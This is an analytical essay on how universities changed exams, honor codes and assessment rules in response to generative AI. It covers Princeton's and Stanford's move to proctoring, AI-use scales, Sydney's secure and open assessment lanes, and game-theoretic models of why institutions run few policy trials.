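Princeton's change took less than three months from the first committee vote to the new rule. Gordin (2026) records in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* that the Committee on Examinations and Standing approved the proposal unanimously on April 7, 2026, and that a faculty policy committee endorsed it on April 22. The full faculty passed it on May 11 with one vote against, and it took effect on July 1. Bonette (2026) reports in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* that undergraduates as well as faculty had asked the dean's office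 for the change, and that it was endorsed by current and former chairs of the Honor Committee, the student-run body that judges accusations of cheating in exams.

Students as a whole were divided. Isaac Bernstein, who chairs the student government's academics committee, surveyed 806 of them and found 50.1% in favor of proctoring and 44.9% opposed, a gap of 5.2 percentage points, or about 42 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the gap would be nearly seven points, so the survey can't establish that more students supported the change than opposed it. The proposal described the result as a majority in favor or indifferent, which is accurate but makes the opposition sound smaller than it was.

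Proctors at Princeton watch the exam without interfering. If they suspect cheating, they write down what they saw, report it to the Honor Committee under their own names, and must be available to testify. They replace classmates as witnesses, who were the least reliable part of the honor system. The accused can question a named witness, which she could not do when a report was anonymous. The students on the committee still decide the case, and the accused keeps the same rights of appeal.

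### How far AI was the cause

The best-known evidence that Stanford's honor code failed predates ChatGPT. The Committee of 12 counted the violations reported each academic year and how many of those reports came from students.

| Academic year | Reported violations | Reported by students |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 136 | 2 |
| 2019–20 | 191 | 0 |
| 2020–21 | 393 | 0 |

The last row is the most striking but the least useful for judging the honor code. Stanford taught remotely that year, so students couldn't watch their classmates. The committee blamed much of the increase in cheating on timed take-home exams, which students could start at any time, even after seeing a friend's copy. The first row is better evidence because exams were still in person that year, yet students filed almost none of the 136 reports.

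Even the figures for 2018–19 somewhat exaggerate the failure. They include cases involving problem sets, essays and computer code, which instructors see and classmates usually don't. A student may also have told an instructor, who then filed the report. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate discusses Stanford’s Honor Code and Fundamental Standard* reports that a university official made this point about the previous year's cases, 98% of which came from teaching staff. But a 2016–17 survey presented at the same meeting supports the committee's conclusion. Half of the students surveyed had seen a violation, and 65% reported taking no action when they did.

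Princeton had the same trouble half a century ago. In a 1978 survey of 529 randomly selected students, 17% admitted to cheating in an in-class exam at least once, 44% said they would not turn in a violator they did not know, and 65% said they would not turn in a friend, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton Notebook* (1979). The Honor Committee was hearing only five to ten cases a year and concluded that students saw far more violations than they reported.

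By 2025, hardly any Princeton students were reporting violations. In The Daily Princetonian's survey of 501 graduating seniors, about 45% said they had known of a violation and chosen not to report it, while 0.4% had reported one, according to an Inside Higher Ed article reposted by AACRAO, an association of registrars and admissions officers. Such low reporting is compatible with the Committee of 12's finding that most of Princeton's honor cases began with a student's report. The Honor Committee handles in-class exams, and if only students were in the room, most cases had to start with them, even if there were very few reports.

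AI therefore did not break the reporting system at either university. When almost nobody who sees cheating reports it, making cheating harder to see barely lowers the chance of being caught. The stronger case against AI is that it increased the temptation to cheat. In the same survey of seniors, 28% said they had used ChatGPT on an assignment that specifically prohibited it, more than twice the share a year earlier. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) also reports an increase in AI-related honor cases, although a committee looking for AI use may find more of it.

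The 28% figure covers assignments, however, and proctors in an exam room cannot prevent students from using ChatGPT at home. Students have also cheated in large numbers without AI. In a Stanford algorithms course in 2022, the instructors heard that many students had broken the rules on a 48-hour take-home midterm by working together, and offered them a chance to withdraw their answers without further penalty. About 30% of the 465 students did so.

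AI did change the politics of proctoring. Brian Conrad, a mathematics professor who served on both Stanford committees, credits ChatGPT with a significant role in getting the pilot through student government because it made existing problems more obvious, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026). At Princeton, requests for proctoring became more frequent in the six months before the proposal, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor, called AI "the breaking point". AI gave both universities a reason to fix honor systems that their own surveys had shown to be failing for years.

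Not every college responded to AI by requiring proctored exams. At Middlebury College in Vermont, a proposal to introduce proctoring across the college failed in December 2025, although the economics department has proctored its exams since 2014.

### A slow change and a fast one

Stanford and Princeton ended up with similar exams by very different routes. At Stanford, a motion passed 21 to 12, and almost three years later nearly the same rule passed unanimously. In that time, the university gained the students' consent, a testing center, trained proctors and experience with large classes. Patricia Burchat, a physics professor, told the Senate that students now arrived at exams expecting a proctor. The drawback of the delay was that most courses went without supervision while AI tools improved.

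Princeton could move faster partly because the students who ran its honor system supported the change. Its faculty voted before anyone had decided how many proctors a class of a given size would need, and Bernstein reported that students worried about differences between departments. The university planned to give instructors a guide by the start of the fall term. Voting this early was a reasonable risk, since proctoring is routine at almost every other university and a pilot was unlikely to uncover a serious problem.

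Stanford's decision to make proctoring optional is harder to defend than its caution. Poehlmann defended the option by pointing to the variety of Stanford's courses. Instructors know what their courses are meant to teach, which is a good reason to let them decide whether to hold an exam and what materials to allow. But once they require students to work alone in a room, the need for supervision depends little on the subject. An instructor who chooses to proctor may also seem to distrust her own class, whereas Princeton's requirement gives students no reason to take it personally. Stanford's working group now strongly recommends proctoring for high-stakes assessments, so practice may become more uniform even if the rule still leaves the choice to instructors.

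### Rewriting the code without naming AI

Universities can also change what a code prohibits. Stanford's 2023 code and Dartmouth College's 2024 clause on course rules both cover AI through general wording, without naming it.

Stanford's 2023 honor code prohibits giving or accepting "unpermitted academic aid" in any graded work. The University of Hong Kong had treated ChatGPT as a person, but Stanford did not have to, because aid can come from software. Students still have to learn from their instructors what is permitted, and the code asks instructors to give clear guidance in the syllabus. In April 2025 Xavier Millan, the working group's student co-chair, told the Faculty Senate that students still wanted to know more about what each course allowed, especially with AI.

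The Committee of 12 had suggested a way to make instructors explain their rules. It wanted the university to dismiss a case unless the alleged offense violated clear written guidance or was something every field recognizes as cheating. The committee considered using ChatGPT in an exam without permission so obviously wrong that no syllabus had to mention it. But a student who used ChatGPT to improve an essay would have had a good defense if the syllabus didn't address it. The committee passed the idea to the working group to investigate.

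Dartmouth's honor policy change, dated June 18, 2024, gives instructors discretion over collaboration, "what tools they allow", and how they run exams. Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring* explains that the sentence granting this discretion also ended the ban on proctoring. An instructor can now prohibit ChatGPT and supervise the exam under the same clause, but the clause sets no default for courses whose instructors have not mentioned AI.

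General wording in an honor code doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list of products. Stanford needed five bodies to agree on a change to its code, so it names particular technologies in guidance instead. In its 2026–27 guidance, Stanford prohibits phones, smart watches and smart glasses during assessments unless the instructor allows them, and tells students with smart prescription glasses to bring an ordinary pair.

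### Objections to supervised exams

Stanford undergraduates argued in 2023 that proctors would make students feel like suspects. Dartmouth's teaching center says that a student who behaves honestly under supervision may only be complying with the rules, and so loses the chance to show integrity. Several Princeton alumni wrote to the university's alumni magazine in similar terms. Gerald Golden, of the class of 1957, grieved that the honor system was "now defunct".

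Cheating in unsupervised exams also harms honest students, whose grades are lower by comparison. Under the old codes, these students had to report people they lived with. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, thinks it is unfair to expect students to resist AI, watch others and concentrate on their own exams at once. Randolph College, in Virginia, lets students choose to take a test in a proctored room. The psychologist Holly Tatum says many like this option because nobody can then accuse them of cheating. Few colleges could rely on that arrangement alone, since students who intend to cheat will choose not to be proctored.

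Becerra and other student senators also worried that proctors would watch Black and brown students more closely. Stanford trains its proctors to avoid this. The Committee of 12 replied that it had no evidence that students watching each other were less biased. That is a fair point about the old system, but it does not show that proctors are unbiased.

Supervised exams create practical problems for students with disabilities. Dartmouth warns that a proctor may misread the eye movements of a student with a visual impairment, or the movements of a student who fidgets to concentrate. Other students cannot sit still for long, or need extra time or a separate room. Stanford's disability office supports about 15% of undergraduates. At that rate, a class the size of the 2022 algorithms course would include about 70 of these students, though not all would need different exam conditions. Poehlmann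 told the Faculty Senate that the testing center had to expand more quickly and that arranging these exams was "a huge ask on faculty right now".

Space and staff are expensive too. The Committee of 12 complained that Stanford kept demolishing classroom buildings without replacing the space, and the working group has discussed holding large exams in the evening. Bertram Gallant calls proctoring a "medium-security" measure. Staff can check identities and look for phones and smart glasses in a class of 30, but with 600 students and ten minutes between classes they can hardly check identities. Paying for one proctor in a large hall may therefore provide little protection.

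The evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that proctoring reduces cheating. Dartmouth cites surveys and field experiments in which students were more likely to cheat without supervision. A nationwide American study from the early 1960s, mentioned in Princeton's 1979 report, found twice as much cheating in closely proctored exams as in lightly supervised ones. But universities may have supervised most closely where they already expected cheating, so the study does not show that proctoring caused it.

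The most serious objection is that universities will assess only what students can do in a supervised room. Stanford students admitted to violations mostly on problem sets and computer code, so proctoring exams does not address most violations unless exams also count for more of the grade. Conrad expects that they will, and regrets that homework can no longer count for as much. Dartmouth points out that a timed, handwritten essay partly tests handwriting, memory and speed, even if the course is meant to teach literary analysis.

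Kathryn Stoner, a political scientist at Stanford, dropped a take-home midterm from her course on Russia because she worried that students were using AI to complete it. She switched to software that supervises students and restricts what they can open on their computers. The software failed for one student, who had to write her essays by hand. Jackson Juzang, a recent graduate of Haverford College, in Pennsylvania, told WHYY that he had almost never taken an exam there. He finished projects in his own time instead, and said that the college's honor code had helped him learn.

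## Rules overtaken by better models, and the move to central standards

Many of the rules that universities wrote in 2023 depended on what AI could do that year, or on how students used it, and they went out of date as the software improved. Supervised exams are less affected, since they work in much the same way however good ChatGPT gets. Universities partly expected their rules to become outdated. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari classified, 32 were provisional in some way, such as interim guidance or pages under review.

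### Assignments meant to defeat chatbots

When ChatGPT first appeared, instructors could often find tasks it did badly. It could not search the web, so it had no information about last week's lecture or a local news story, and it often made up references. Some instructors responded by setting assignments on recent events, local data or the student's own experience. This approach depended on the weaknesses lasting, but within a few years chatbots could search the web and read slides or data that a student uploaded.

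Ansari calls such features "friction" because they make it harder to get a good answer from AI, though they become less effective as models improve. The alternative, "assurance", depends much less on the limits of current AI and includes supervised tasks and oral examinations. Ansari's example is an assignment to describe the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory in 500 words, which a chatbot can do easily. An instructor could instead supply a new case and ask whether Bandura's theory or a rival explains it better. AI can still draft a plausible answer if the student pastes in the case. But if the student also has to defend her choices in a short conversation, she needs to understand the answer even if AI drafted it.

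Not everyone accepts that friction is temporary. Gonsalves, whom Ansari cites, argues that tasks with a lot of practical and personal context resist AI because it handles complexity and personal interpretation poorly, but the evidence for this is from 2023. In a later experiment at two British universities, markers could not reliably tell which work had input from AI, and more realistic tasks made no difference. Realistic assignments may still be worth setting because students learn from them, but they do not show who did the work.

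### Rules that named one product

ChatGPT appears by name in 26% of the 91 policies that Díaz and colleagues analyzed. They doubt that such wording will last now that students can also use Claude, Gemini, Copilot and many open-source models. A student whose syllabus bans only "ChatGPT" could reasonably ask whether the ban covers Claude. Universities can easily avoid this problem with broader wording, as in the instructions for Yang's exam at Minnesota, which banned AI tools in general and named ChatGPT only as an example.

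A harder assumption to fix is that using AI is a separate act, in which a student opens a website, types a question and copies the answer. Many students now have AI in the programs they already use for writing, searching and coding. In a May 2026 post quoted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Blinded by the traffic lights* (2026), the Australian academic Mark Bassett argues that this makes the idea of switching AI on and off for a task "incoherent". That goes too far, since a university can still switch it off in an exam room, and an instructor can forbid students to let any software write sentences for them. But a rule now has to describe what the software does to the work, because a student who accepts a suggested sentence in her word processor may not think she is using AI.

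The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 can also do the copying. An agent carries out a series of steps on its own, including in a web browser. A student who lets one use her account can have it open the course site, read the week's material, answer the quiz and post in the discussion forum. Weekly quizzes and posts used to give instructors of online courses some evidence that students were keeping up, but now an agent may be completing them.

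*Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), a resource commissioned by the Australian regulator TEQSA, calls for rigorous scrutiny of any task that students do digitally or in their own time. That scrutiny would be hardest on degrees taught entirely online, because their students may never meet an examiner in person.

### Scales of permitted use

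Graded scales set several levels of permission in place of a choice between banning and allowing AI. In April 2023, *The AI Assessment Scale* (Furze, 2023) proposed five levels, from "no AI" to "full AI". The second level, for example, lets students use AI to brainstorm early in their work. Leon Furze, a former head of English at a school, developed the scale with Mike Perkins and Jasper Roe. Institutions around the world adopted it, and it exists in more than thirty languages, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026). Other institutions wrote their own, such as University College London, which has three categories, and ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, which has a nine-level glossary. Ansari found defined categories of AI use in 31 of the 55 documents.

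A scale gives instructors and students a shared vocabulary, which many early rules lacked. But it works only if students obey it, because nobody can see whether a student writing a take-home essay stopped at brainstorming. Better models also made breaking the rule more tempting, since a student who used AI for more than brainstorming was now more likely to get a good essay.

The original scale took some account of this. Its "no AI" level was for work that students did under supervision, by hand or in exam conditions. Handwriting alone is weak protection, because a student at home can copy out ChatGPT's text, but supervision and exam conditions are enforceable. Many institutions used the label without these conditions. *How (not) to use the AIAS* (Furze, 2025) introduced a commentary on misuse of the scale, in which its three authors objected to "no AI" labels that nobody could enforce and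 to institutions that labeled their existing assessments without changing them.

The authors had already revised the scale. In *AIAS*, Furze (2024) described an informal "version zero" from early 2023 as a stop-gap and explained why they had replaced the red-to-green traffic-light colors of the later published version. The new colors did not make any level easier to enforce. By 2026, in *Beyond Scales*, Furze described every framework for AI in education, including this one, as useful for a time and then insufficient. Furze still defends scales as a starting point because most teachers and students do not yet use several AI tools at once for everything they do.

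### Changing the assessment instead of the instructions

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that scales fail for the same reason as most other AI rules. They distinguish *discursive* changes, which only give students instructions they are free to ignore, from *structural* changes, which alter how the assessment works. Forbidding AI in a history essay is a discursive change, while having students write part of the essay in class or questioning them about it afterwards is a structural one. Drivers stop at a red light partly because the police can fine them, but a red label on an essay has no comparable enforcement. Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion".

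The article had more than 25,000 reads in nine weeks, according to SARUA's *Assessment needs serious rethinking*. Others soon applied the distinction. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), for instance, finds that most of the policies it lists are discursive.

Ansari cites a British business school where 74% of students did not complete the mandatory declaration of AI use on their coursework cover sheets. If students skip a form attached to the work itself, they may not follow a rule in the syllabus much more often.

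The other finding comes from a compulsory undergraduate course with 1,066 students over five years. From 2021 to 2024 it had a take-home exam, and between 2.1% and 5.7% of students failed. In 2025 the course switched to a supervised exam with the same content, grading and examiner, and 18.4% failed. The switch clearly affected who passed, but AI may not explain all of the difference. The failure rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so students must also have benefited from their notes, more time or each other's help at home. The study reports the result as an association because other things changed in the same year.

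Corbin and colleagues have received several replies. Carrigan, in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, largely agrees with them but objects that redesigning assessment takes a long time and universities are short of money. People could stop trusting degrees before the work is finished, so universities need workable instructions in the meantime. A personal page at the University of Manchester, responding to a proposal for an in-person component in every assessment, warns that universities may mistake verification for learning.

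Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia defends limited use of AI as a separate category. According to Ansari, Curtis would enforce the limits with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors, and rejects the claim that an assessment has little value for high-stakes purposes if it cannot prevent AI use. A degree depends on dozens of marks, so a few unreliable ones need not ruin it. This defense is weaker if the same students use AI in every course, because their unreliable marks then accumulate instead of averaging out.

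Instructions do affect behavior. Two-thirds of Harvard's 2026 seniors did not report ever using AI without permission, and Contractor and Reyes found that policies can influence how much students use it. But an instructor grading essays does not know which students followed the rule, so instructions can reduce AI use without making any particular mark trustworthy. That is a good reason to use structural checks for the results a degree depends on, and instructions for the rest.

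### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney turned this argument into policy. Danny Liu, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap*, works there and had proposed a "two-lane approach" with Adam Bridgeman in 2023. They started from the view that universities could neither design assignments that AI would fail nor keep up with its improvement. As an early step, the university had staff record whether each assessment allowed AI and whether it was secure, with "Not considered" among the options.

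The University of Sydney's full system began in the second semester of 2025. Under *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, every assessment is either secure or open.

| | Secure (lane 1) | Open (lane 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To check what students have learned | To help students learn |
| Supervision | In person | Not required |
| Use of AI | The examiner may allow, restrict or prohibit it | Instructors may not restrict or prohibit it |
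| Level of planning | Mainly the whole degree | Mainly the individual course |

An instructor chooses a category for each assessment, then a type within that category. Secure types include written and oral exams, tests during the semester, supervised practical work and placements. For these, staff must be able to keep out phones, smart glasses, rings and earpieces. Essays, reports and dissertations are open, so students may use AI for them and instructors should help them use it well. Instructors can also combine the two categories. A student might prepare a presentation with AI as an open task, then answer live questions as a secure one.

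The university then maps each degree's learning outcomes to its secure assessments, so that every graduate has shown the main skills under supervision at some point. It repeated the classification for courses starting in the first semester of 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *Assessment feedback framework*. Mapping whole degrees will take longer.

Sydney plans secure assessments for each degree rather than for each course, because supervision is expensive, inconvenient and intrusive. In 2024 it offered about 6,700 courses (counting each run of a course separately), with around 30,000 assessments. It held about 1,900 formal exams and 460 tests during the semester, and students sat them 287,000 times in all. If every course had needed its own exam or test, Sydney would have had to run nearly three times as many. Some courses could have used supervised classes or placements instead,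 but these need trained staff too.

Instructors lose some discretion under this system. A lecturer who thinks first-year students should learn to write without AI cannot forbid it in a take-home essay. She can only persuade them or have them write under supervision. Although she could not have enforced a ban, some students would have obeyed it.

Planning assessment across a whole degree is difficult because, if a student can pass most courses with unlimited help from AI, the few secure assessments have to cover everything that matters. The University of New South Wales requires at least one secure assessment for each of a program's intended learning outcomes, and a student who fails an outcome's only secure assessment fails the course, according to UNSW's *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet*. This prevents gaps in what is securely assessed, but it also means a student can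 fail a course because of one bad day.

Sydney's system also assumes that supervisors can keep AI out of the room. Furze expects the two-lane approach to become insufficient in the same way as the scales, and cites work by Corbin, Sharpe and Dawson on wearable AI. They point out that supervision works only if using AI is separate from the student's own thinking and produces observable behavior. Smart glasses weaken both conditions. Furze also describes a talk at which Sue Sharpe, of Deakin University, raised a problem for students with disabilities, whose assistive technology increasingly contains AI. Banning AI from the room may put these students at a disadvantage, and exempting them may lead others to accuse them of cheating.

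### The Australian regulator's guidance

Sydney was not acting alone. TEQSA published principles for assessment in November 2023, and by July 2024 every Australian higher education provider had submitted a plan for dealing with AI. The resource by Lodge and colleagues followed in September 2025. It describes three approaches that universities were already taking:

- **Planning across the whole degree.** Teaching teams choose a limited number of supervised assessments together. This needs fewer of them in the long run, but the change is expensive, academics may resist it, and there are few successful examples in degrees with many electives.
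- **Securing every course.** Each course has at least one secure task that students must pass. A university can introduce this quickly and instructors keep their autonomy, but it depends on dozens of separate tasks all being secure.
- **Combining the two.** A university coordinates assessment for some groups of courses, such as those in a major, and secures the others one by one. This suits complex degrees, but students may find the variation confusing.

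Lodge and colleagues prefer the first approach, and suggest that a university could secure individual courses in the meantime. They doubt that partial permission works, because allowing any AI use in a task usually amounts to allowing it for the whole task. They also warn that staff may fall back on timed exams because these are familiar, which would make assessment narrower and less fair.

Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* presents the resource as a warning to universities that had done little, but its legal force is milder than that. TEQSA describes it as not meant to be prescriptive, and it is not one of the agency's formal guidance notes. It does, however, tie the problem to a binding standard that requires universities to have students demonstrate the learning outcomes of their degrees. A university that ignored the advice would still need another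 way to meet the standard.

The resource does not independently confirm the structural argument, because Dawson and Liu helped write it. But its expert contributors include critics such as Curtis, so the drafters at least had access to the objections.

### Cape Town, Brown and Chicago

The University of Cape Town centralized less, adopting a university-wide framework that consists largely of principles and leaves most of the rules to instructors. It endorsed the framework in June 2025, when it also decided to drop its AI detector. Mashinini lists the principles as a human-centered approach to education, critical understanding of AI, fair access to AI tools, and a balance between innovation and ethics. Sukaina Walji, who directs the university's center for teaching, still tells students to follow their lecturers' guidelines on what an assessment allows. The university also gives students free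 access to some AI platforms through agreements with Microsoft and Google, and has run a six-week course on AI for educators since 2024.

The education scholar Jonathan Jansen, one of the critics who thought Cape Town had acted too late, argued on legal grounds that a university cannot discipline a student "unless there's a policy that pre-exists the practice". His argument applies to many universities that relied on guidance instead of a policy.

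Brown University had not settled on a common standard by the summer of 2026, when a committee reviewed course policies to prepare for a university-wide conversation about "baseline expectations" for AI in academic work. In the meantime, the committee gave instructors sample statements and a web tool that assembles a policy from lists of prohibited and allowed uses. To make the tool, it had Google's Gemini write 114 learning outcomes for courses in various fields, then list the uses of AI that would undermine or support them. After the committee reviewed these lists, they contained 18 possible prohibitions and 19 permitted uses. Instructors can now write much more precise policies than they could by choosing from three statements, but two courses are less likely to end up with the same rule.

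The University of Chicago centralized access to AI while some of its programs banned using it. In June 2026 its president, Paul Alivisatos, announced that all students, faculty and staff would get Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's AI product, according to Tozal (2026) in *University of Chicago gave everyone AI*. That summer Jenny Trinitapoli, head of the undergraduate social sciences division, wrote a memo banning AI and in-class devices in the Social Sciences Core, part of the university's general education program, according to Barb in *Not Everything Needs to Be Accelerated*. Students there must generally read, write and analyze without AI, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Sometimes the best classroom technology is no technology at all* (2026). Gable reports in *The Value of the Humanities Is the Human* that the humanities Core also had to adapt to technology bans.

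The University of Chicago Law School bars first-year students from using phones, tablets or laptops in class from fall 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *University of Chicago bans use of phones laptops for law students* (2026). But the school's *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026) also describes its licenses with leading AI companies, so that students can use the same tools as practicing lawyers. The school had consulted law firms and alumni, who wanted graduates who could both think independently and use AI.

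These policies are compatible, because having a tool does not entitle a student to use it for every task, as with a calculator in an arithmetic test. The programs also set their rules at a sensible level, since a rule for the whole Core treats students in different sections alike, while an advanced course can still require AI. But the laptop ban is easier to enforce than the AI ban. An instructor can see a laptop in a seminar room, whereas a ban on using AI for reading and writing at home depends on compliance by students who now have Claude through the university.

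### Data protection and approved tools

Universities centralized data protection and the approval of tools with much less argument. An instructor can judge whether AI would spoil her assignment, but she cannot negotiate a contract with Microsoft. If she pastes students' work into an unapproved chatbot, the university may have broken privacy law, whatever subject she teaches. Academic freedom does not justify letting each instructor decide how to handle student records.

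At the state universities LaFrance studied, central administrations already handled these matters in 2025. In the EDUCAUSE surveys, the share of respondents who reported an acceptable use policy covering AI rose from 23% to 39% in a year. That is a quick increase for a formal policy, but most respondents still did not report one.

The documents that instructors and students read about coursework often lack rules on data. Only 14% of the policies that Díaz and colleagues analyzed mention data protection or confidentiality. Some universities whose policies omit it probably cover it in separate documents from their IT departments, but an instructor choosing a tool for her class may never open those.

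Their own university, the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, is an example of central control. It offers general AI services from Microsoft and Google under agreements with explicit clauses on data processing. For sensitive data, it is developing smaller models that run on its own computers. It has concluded that premium licenses for all staff and students would cost too much, and plans to give different groups different levels of access.

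If a university lets students use AI in every take-home task, as Sydney does, those who pay for the best models may have an unfair advantage. Uppsala University, in Sweden, requires free access to approved tools whenever a course expects students to use AI, according to Ansari, but no instructor could afford to guarantee that access alone.

### When the maker updates an approved system

After a university approves an AI system, the company that makes it can still change it. Poudyal, who also ran the study of 20 Australian universities, discusses this in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, published in Internet Policy Review in November 2026. Suppose a university approves a tool that drafts feedback for lecturers, and an update then lets it propose grades and upload them once the lecturer clicks "Confirm". The lecturer still formally makes the final decision, but the software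 has already suggested the grade and a reason for it. The update would matter a great deal at Sydney, which allows approved AI for feedback but prohibits AI-driven marks in assessments that count toward the final result. The University of Melbourne lets AI support marking if staff review the output and remain responsible.

Poudyal would require a new review when a tool moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct decisions changes, or when a person steps in later in the process than before. Academic officials would use information from technical and purchasing staff to decide whether the earlier approval still held. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new formal assessment after a substantial modification to certain high-risk systems. Its rules for high-risk uses in education apply from December 2, 2027.

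Tying reviews to particular changes makes sense because companies update AI products too often for any committee to examine every version. But Poudyal's list would miss some important updates. For example, a writing assistant that the university approved for grammar might gain the ability to draft whole essays. Students could then use it in ways the university never considered, but the update would not trigger a review because the tool has not started grading anyone or changed any misconduct procedure. A fourth trigger, for new abilities that students can use in their coursework, would cover this. The university would also need a contract that requires the company to announce such changes in advance.

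### What central standards settled

Central standards worked best on questions that have the same answer in every course. One office can check a contract, pay for access and set a default rule, and one committee can make sure a degree includes enough supervised work. These decisions also spared instructors some work. Instructors at Sydney, for example, no longer have to look for forbidden AI use in take-home essays.

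A central rule does not help students who don't know it. Brandeis University, in Massachusetts, revised its code for 2026–27 and emailed students about it in August. The code prohibits AI in any course whose instructor has not given guidance. In a small survey the following month, only 13 of 31 students knew they needed written permission, according to The Justice's *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026). The other 18 thought they could use AI to at least some degree. About three-quarters also said policies still differed between their courses. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it shows students can misunderstand even a clear default.

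Instructors still have to design and grade the work. Sydney's policy allows a history lecturer's students to use AI for an essay, but she has to decide what a good essay looks like when AI can write a competent one in a minute. She might give more credit for original sources, or ask students to find the errors in an AI draft, though AI can help with both. She has little research to guide her. Of the 27 sources on assessment design that Ansari reviewed, only five were empirical studies, and no one has tried most of the proposed designs in real courses.

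## Whether universities learned from one another

Thousands of universities faced the same questions about AI from the end of 2022, so a lecturer with little research to guide her might have hoped to learn from others. Supporters of decentralized governance see it as one of the system's main advantages that many bodies can try different rules and the rest can adopt the ones that work. But this requires somebody to measure the effects of each rule and the other bodies to hear about the results.

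### What theories of decentralization predict

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Justice Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 US Supreme Court case. The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to open an ice plant. Brandeis wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) reports that people have since used this argument in the Supreme Court to defend letting states set policy on matters from physician-assisted suicide to jury trials.

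Brandeis argued that the Court should not forbid an experiment, because trial and error had served science and invention well and a failure in one state would not endanger the others. He did not explain how other states would find out whether the experiment had worked. A state can pass a law without measuring its effects, whereas a scientist decides what to measure before starting.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric systems, in which several authorities at different levels make rules independently within their own domains. Universities fit this description because governments, central administrations, departments and instructors all make some of the rules. Ostrom expected such systems to encourage experiments, but she also wanted ways to assess each experiment's costs and benefits, and networks to share that information among small units. *The Continuing Case for a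 Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists six advantages of these systems, including mutual learning and resilience.

*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) describes a European Union arrangement that makes comparison compulsory. Member states and EU institutions agree on broad goals, such as good water quality, and on how to measure progress. National authorities may pursue the goals as they see fit. In return, they must regularly report their results and submit to a peer review that compares them with authorities using other methods. The participants then revise the goals and measures based on what they have learned. A university in such a scheme could leave AI rules to its instructors, but it would have to report what its students learned and defend those results when they were compared with results from universities that had chosen differently.

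The scheme does not need a government to run it. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, give the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that arose after governments failed to agree on a treaty and that certifies sustainable forestry. They caution that many international schemes are new and may not work well. Still, an association of universities could have tried something similar for AI.

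The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell offered a less hopeful account in 1983. In a later reprint, DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, argue that organizations in the same field grow more alike even as they try to change. They describe three processes:

- **Coercive:** outside pressure, such as a law, pushes organizations toward a common standard.
- **Mimetic:** organizations that are unsure what to do copy others.
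- **Normative:** people with the same training and professional networks bring the same ideas to their employers.

Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* explains that copying is an easy way to reduce uncertainty and avoid standing out. DiMaggio and Powell link copying to unclear goals and poorly understood technology, and universities had both in early 2023. On this account, universities would adopt similar AI rules whether or not anyone knew the rules worked.

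### Why each university may wait for another to run the test

Universities may fail to test their rules even if they would all benefit from the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trial can show which of two AI rules works better. Running the trial costs a university 2, and the result is worth 3 to every university, including those that only read about it. A second trial adds nothing. If there were only one university, it would run the trial, because it would gain 3 − 2 = 1. If there were two, each would prefer that the other run it, because it would then gain 3 instead of 1.

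Suppose each university tests with probability q, without knowing what the other will do. A university that tests always gains 1. A university that waits gains 3 if the other tests and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3q. In the symmetric equilibrium, both use the same q and neither can do better by changing it, so testing and waiting must have the same average gain. Therefore 3q = 1, and q is 1/3. The chance that neither tests is (2/3)², or 4/9.

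With n universities, waiting pays off if at least one of the other n − 1 runs the trial:

3[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹] = 1, so (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2/3

chance that nobody tests = (1 − q)ⁿ = (2/3)^(n/(n − 1))

| Universities | Chance that a given university tests | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 44% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 66% |

As the number of universities grows, the chance that none of them runs a trial rises toward 2/3, even though the result would help more of them. With 100 universities, a trial that costs 2 would produce total benefits of 300. If they split the cost equally, each would contribute 0.02 and have a net gain of 2.98, compared with an expected gain of 1 in the equilibrium.

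In other equilibria, one university always tests and the rest wait. These work well if everyone knows which university will test, so an association or regulator could solve the problem by choosing one, without writing any rules for the others. But if the trial cost 4 instead of 2, no university would run it unless others helped to pay.

Callander and Harstad study a richer version of this problem in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (working paper 2013, journal article 2015). Two districts each choose a policy and decide whether to experiment with it. An experiment costs k and succeeds with probability p. Success raises the policy's value by 1. Each district can then keep its own policy or adopt its neighbor's.

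Suppose p is 0.5 and k is 0.3. A district on its own would experiment, since its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3. But if an identical neighbor is already experimenting with the same policy, a second experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. The district's expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the cost, so it waits. The second experiment would still be worth running for the two districts together, since their combined expected gain would be 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

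In Callander and Harstad's model, moderately similar districts choose policies that suit their neighbors *less*, so that the neighbors cannot easily copy them and have to run their own experiments. The districts' policies therefore move apart, when they should move closer together so that each district could use the other's results. Callander and Harstad object that Brandeis overlooked this problem, and that an experiment that poses no risk to other states may also bring them no benefit.

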